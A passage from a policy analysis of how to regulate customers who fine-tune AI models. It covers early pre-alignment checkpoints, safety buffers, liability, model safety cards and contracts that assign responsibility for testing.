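Williams and colleagues suggest limits such as stopping customers from fine-tuning with more than 10% of the original training compute, or doing extra checks on those who want to. For a model like Beam, 10% of the pre-training compute would cover about 2.4 trillion tokens, so hardly any customer would reach the limit. They also suggest that original developers check customers' training data for material about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and withdraw access from customers who use it. This check is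 more relevant than the compute limit to a chemistry company with a modest archive. They acknowledge that weapons-related data can be hard to distinguish from ordinary biology.

Only a host can withdraw access effectively, as *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) also points out.

### How a buffer would work

A buffer is room left between a model's measured abilities and the level its developer considers dangerous, to allow for later modification. The condition could be written as

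score without safeguards + largest expected gain from permitted training < danger threshold

Williams and colleagues want original developers to tell customers how much further training a test's safety buffer covers. In a hypothetical test with a danger threshold of 50, an early checkpoint scores 35. The developer's experiments suggest that training on 10 billion tokens of specialist text would add at most 8 points, and the developer allows another 4 for methods it has not tried. With this 12-point buffer, the total is 47, so the developer can sell the checkpoint for training on up to 10 billion tokens. A customer with 100 billion tokens would be outside the buffer and would need a new test.

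A host can stop the training at 10 billion tokens, but a seller that hands over the weights has to plan for the most training anyone is likely to do. Some checkpoints might therefore be safe enough to host but not to hand over.

The expected gain is difficult to estimate. Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) write in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* that they know of no way to set firm limits on how much a given amount of fine-tuning will change a model, and doubt that one will appear soon. *From Data to Behavior* (2026) describes a method for predicting unintended changes from the data before training starts. In one test on a Qwen model, it predicted that an unintended behaviour would appear 23.2% of the time, but the actual rate after training was 63.4%. The method correctly predicted a large increase where simpler checks of the data predicted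 none, but a buffer based on its estimate would have been much too small.

### What customers could do

Customers who have the weights can test the model however they like, add their own safeguards and keep a copy of each version. Duties on these customers matter most because nobody else can monitor the model.

A Forge customer can document its data, test for refusals and report incidents, but it cannot examine the weights or compare its model with a version that Amazon has not released. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that risk management suffers when the company responsible for a risk has little practical control over it. *Gradient Surgery for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2025) states that a provider that fine-tunes and hosts a customer's model is responsible for its safety. That seems too strong when the customer chooses the data and purpose, but the host could hardly argue that it could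 not have stopped the harm.

Voluntary guidance could cover both kinds of customer. Williams and colleagues would advise customers to modify only models that come with technical documentation and a way to report incidents, and to consult the original developer if a change seems to have increased risk.

### What Williams and colleagues recommend

Williams and colleagues propose starting with voluntary guidance for both original and downstream developers. They say any regulation of original developers should also require them to consider how customers might modify their models. Governments should then watch for harm from modified models and add duties for some downstream developers if the other measures prove insufficient. Williams and colleagues prefer this order because it keeps original developers accountable and avoids burdening thousands of small companies before evidence shows this is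 necessary.

They also sketch a test for which downstream developers should have duties. The original model must already be regulated, and the downstream developer must have done one of two things:

- knowingly altered the model's safeguards in a significant way
- made a modification that it has other reasons to believe could create an unacceptable risk

Reasons of the second kind include a warning from the original developer, much better performance on tasks in a high-risk field, and heavy use of compute. A company that met the test would have to register and show either that its changes had not raised the risk to an unacceptable level or that it had taken effective measures against that risk.

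A developer that built on an early checkpoint could fail the first condition because it altered no safeguards. It might meet the second if the seller had warned that the checkpoint lacked safety tuning, so the result could depend on what the seller disclosed. Regulators could close this gap by treating a model that starts without safeguards like one whose safeguards were removed. Williams and colleagues suggest a possible exemption if the original developer has shown that the model could not pose an unacceptable risk even without safeguards, and the same exemption would work for early checkpoints.

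### Objections and replies

The usual objection to regulating customers is the cost to small firms, some of which might leave the market. Williams and colleagues reply that narrow criteria would exempt most of them. Hacker and Holweg would let small firms use templates, codes of conduct and a short review of possible harms, but would not reduce their liability.

Exempting original developers from a safety standard could make the final product less safe if the standard for customers is weak. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) finds this effect in a game-theoretic model where the developer invests in safety first and the customer then adds more.

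The simplest version of their model shows why. Suppose each unit of safety in the final product brings in revenue of 2, which the companies split equally. Each company's cost is half the square of the safety it adds. (These numbers are invented.)

| Rule | Developer adds | Customer adds | Final safety | Developer's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Final product must reach 1.8 | 0 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
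| The same, and developer must add at least 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.5 |

If a safety standard applies only to the customer, the developer earns more by doing no safety work and leaving the customer to meet the standard. The customer still makes a small profit, so the product goes on sale, but it is less safe than it would be without regulation. A seller that skips safety tuning because its customers must do their own would be in a similar position.

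Tsoy (*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, 2026) did not find this backfiring effect in a model with several competing customers. A minimum standard for either the developer or its customers increased safety, although a strict one reduced profits and might drive the developer out of the market. Tsoy also found that without regulation, the developer may invest too little because it does not receive the full benefit of its spending. Both studies are theoretical, and Tsoy's excludes catastrophic risks. Together they give some support for placing duties on both sides, but little for regulating customers alone.

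Another objection is that original developers cannot see what customers train on. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which the provider supplies the model and computing and the customer brings the data and expertise. Automatic scanning by a host would help, but Williams and colleagues warn that monitoring could become widespread surveillance, for example if providers had to store conversations for long periods.

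Customers often lack safety expertise. Williams and colleagues worry that there are too few specialists to write a safety case for every regulated company. In a safety case, a company sets out its reasons and evidence for believing that its system poses an acceptably low risk. They suggest that a customer could instead show that its model stays within the limits of the original developer's safety case. For an early checkpoint, this would work only if the safety case relied on the model's lack of dangerous abilities and not on refusals.

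Each side may also assume the other has done the testing. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) points out that users know best how they will use a system but may not know about weaknesses found earlier in the supply chain. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (2026) argues that current evaluations cover the original models or the finished applications but miss the components in between. If the seller of an early checkpoint tests only its own finished model, and the customer tests only whether the product works, nobody will have tested the customer's model for dangerous knowledge.

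More testing by customers could encourage original developers to test less. *Measuring What Matters* (2025), which proposes safety tests for applications, acknowledges this risk and says such tests should complement the original developer's. The proposals below aim to clarify what has been tested and who should test the rest.

### Records of a model's origin

In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face. Almost all had a model card, and about 75% had safety-specific fields, but much of the safety information was too vague to check. More popular models did not have better documentation.

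Chae and colleagues propose a "safety card" that records the exact base checkpoint, any continued pre-training and the number of tokens used, the kinds of safety tuning the model received, and whether anyone retested the model after changing it. The card states that its safety information applies "only to this specific release and checkpoint", and that whoever modifies the model must update or replace the card. A buyer could then see that a model came from a pre-alignment checkpoint without relying on intercepted network traffic, as with Composer 2.

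The card is meant for open-weight models, though a Forge customer could fill in most of it with Amazon's help. Because companies would report on themselves, they might leave out bad news. Chae and colleagues suggest outside audits, as well as checks by the sites that host models.

Williams and colleagues support similar records, citing EU food law, which requires a business to know who supplied each product and who bought it. Hacker and Holweg propose a voluntary repository of original models and a voluntary register of companies that modify them. They would also change the law to let courts presume an original developer at fault if it had not deposited its model, unless it produced other evidence. To cover early checkpoints, the repository would need to hold them as well as the finished models.

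### Re-testing when behaviour changes

Pacchiardi and colleagues, writing for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, propose measuring how much a modification changes a model. The European Commission (2025) says their study was one of six that informed its guidelines on general-purpose models, but the Commission chose a compute threshold instead.

Their preferred method gives the original and modified models a level in each of four broad abilities, then adds up the differences:

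change = |new₁ − old₁| + |new₂ − old₂| + |new₃ − old₃| + |new₄ − old₄|

If the levels go from 4, 3, 5 and 2 to 4, 3, 7 and 3, the total change is 3. A regulator could require new tests when the total exceeds a set threshold, though Pacchiardi and colleagues leave that threshold to policymakers. Comparing each new version with the original would also reveal a large change made in many small steps.

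The method has a serious gap for early checkpoints because it measures what a model can do, not what it tends to do. A customer's model could have the same abilities as the developer's finished model but never refuse a request, and the measured change would be zero. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest including the model's tendencies in the measurement but leave this to future work.

*Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (2026) includes a sample report on how fine-tuning changed a model's tendencies. The model recommended urgent care 29.0% of the time before fine-tuning and 10.8% afterward. The report presents this drop as evidence of a possible substantial modification under the AI Act but leaves the legal decision to others.

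Hacker and Holweg, like Schnurr, also want the effects of a modification to count when duties are assigned, either alongside compute or instead of it. But effects are harder to measure than compute. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026) found that conclusions about fine-tuned models can change with the choice of safety test and grader. Some models gave incoherent answers, which automated graders judged unreliably. A regulator would therefore have to specify the tests and graders in advance, or companies could choose the ones that showed the least change.

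### Contracts that assign the testing

*AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) recommends giving each task to the companies with the necessary access, information and skills. Original developers would test for dangerous capabilities. Downstream developers would use the results, ask the original developers for more information when they need it, and report serious problems to them.

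Hacker and Holweg propose a similar division. The original developer tests its model on standard benchmarks, and the customer tests the modified version in the setting where people will use it. Running the same tests on both versions helps show where a fault came from. For example, if an insurance chatbot discriminates, the original developer is responsible if the original model does too, and the customer is responsible if only the modified model does.

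Comparing a customer's model with the seller's gives conflicting answers about who is at fault when the customer built on an early checkpoint. Suppose the customer's model explains how to make a poison. The seller's finished model refuses, which suggests that the customer is at fault, but the early checkpoint would also have explained it, which suggests that the seller is. The contract should therefore state which version to compare the customer's model with and who is responsible for teaching the model to refuse.

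Williams and colleagues support contracts that specify forbidden modifications and safe limits, and say these can also settle who bears the cost of liability. The seller of a hosted checkpoint could agree to test it without safeguards, then test the customer's model for dangerous capabilities if the customer trained it beyond an agreed amount. The customer would test refusals and performance in its own field. A Forge contract would probably also have to let Amazon test the customer's model.

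A seller that hands over the weights would need the customer to run the tests, or pay an outside evaluator to run them, and send back the results. If anyone can download the weights, the licence may be the only agreement. Chae and colleagues propose putting usage restrictions in it, but they accept that violations are hard to detect and that licences are difficult to enforce across borders.
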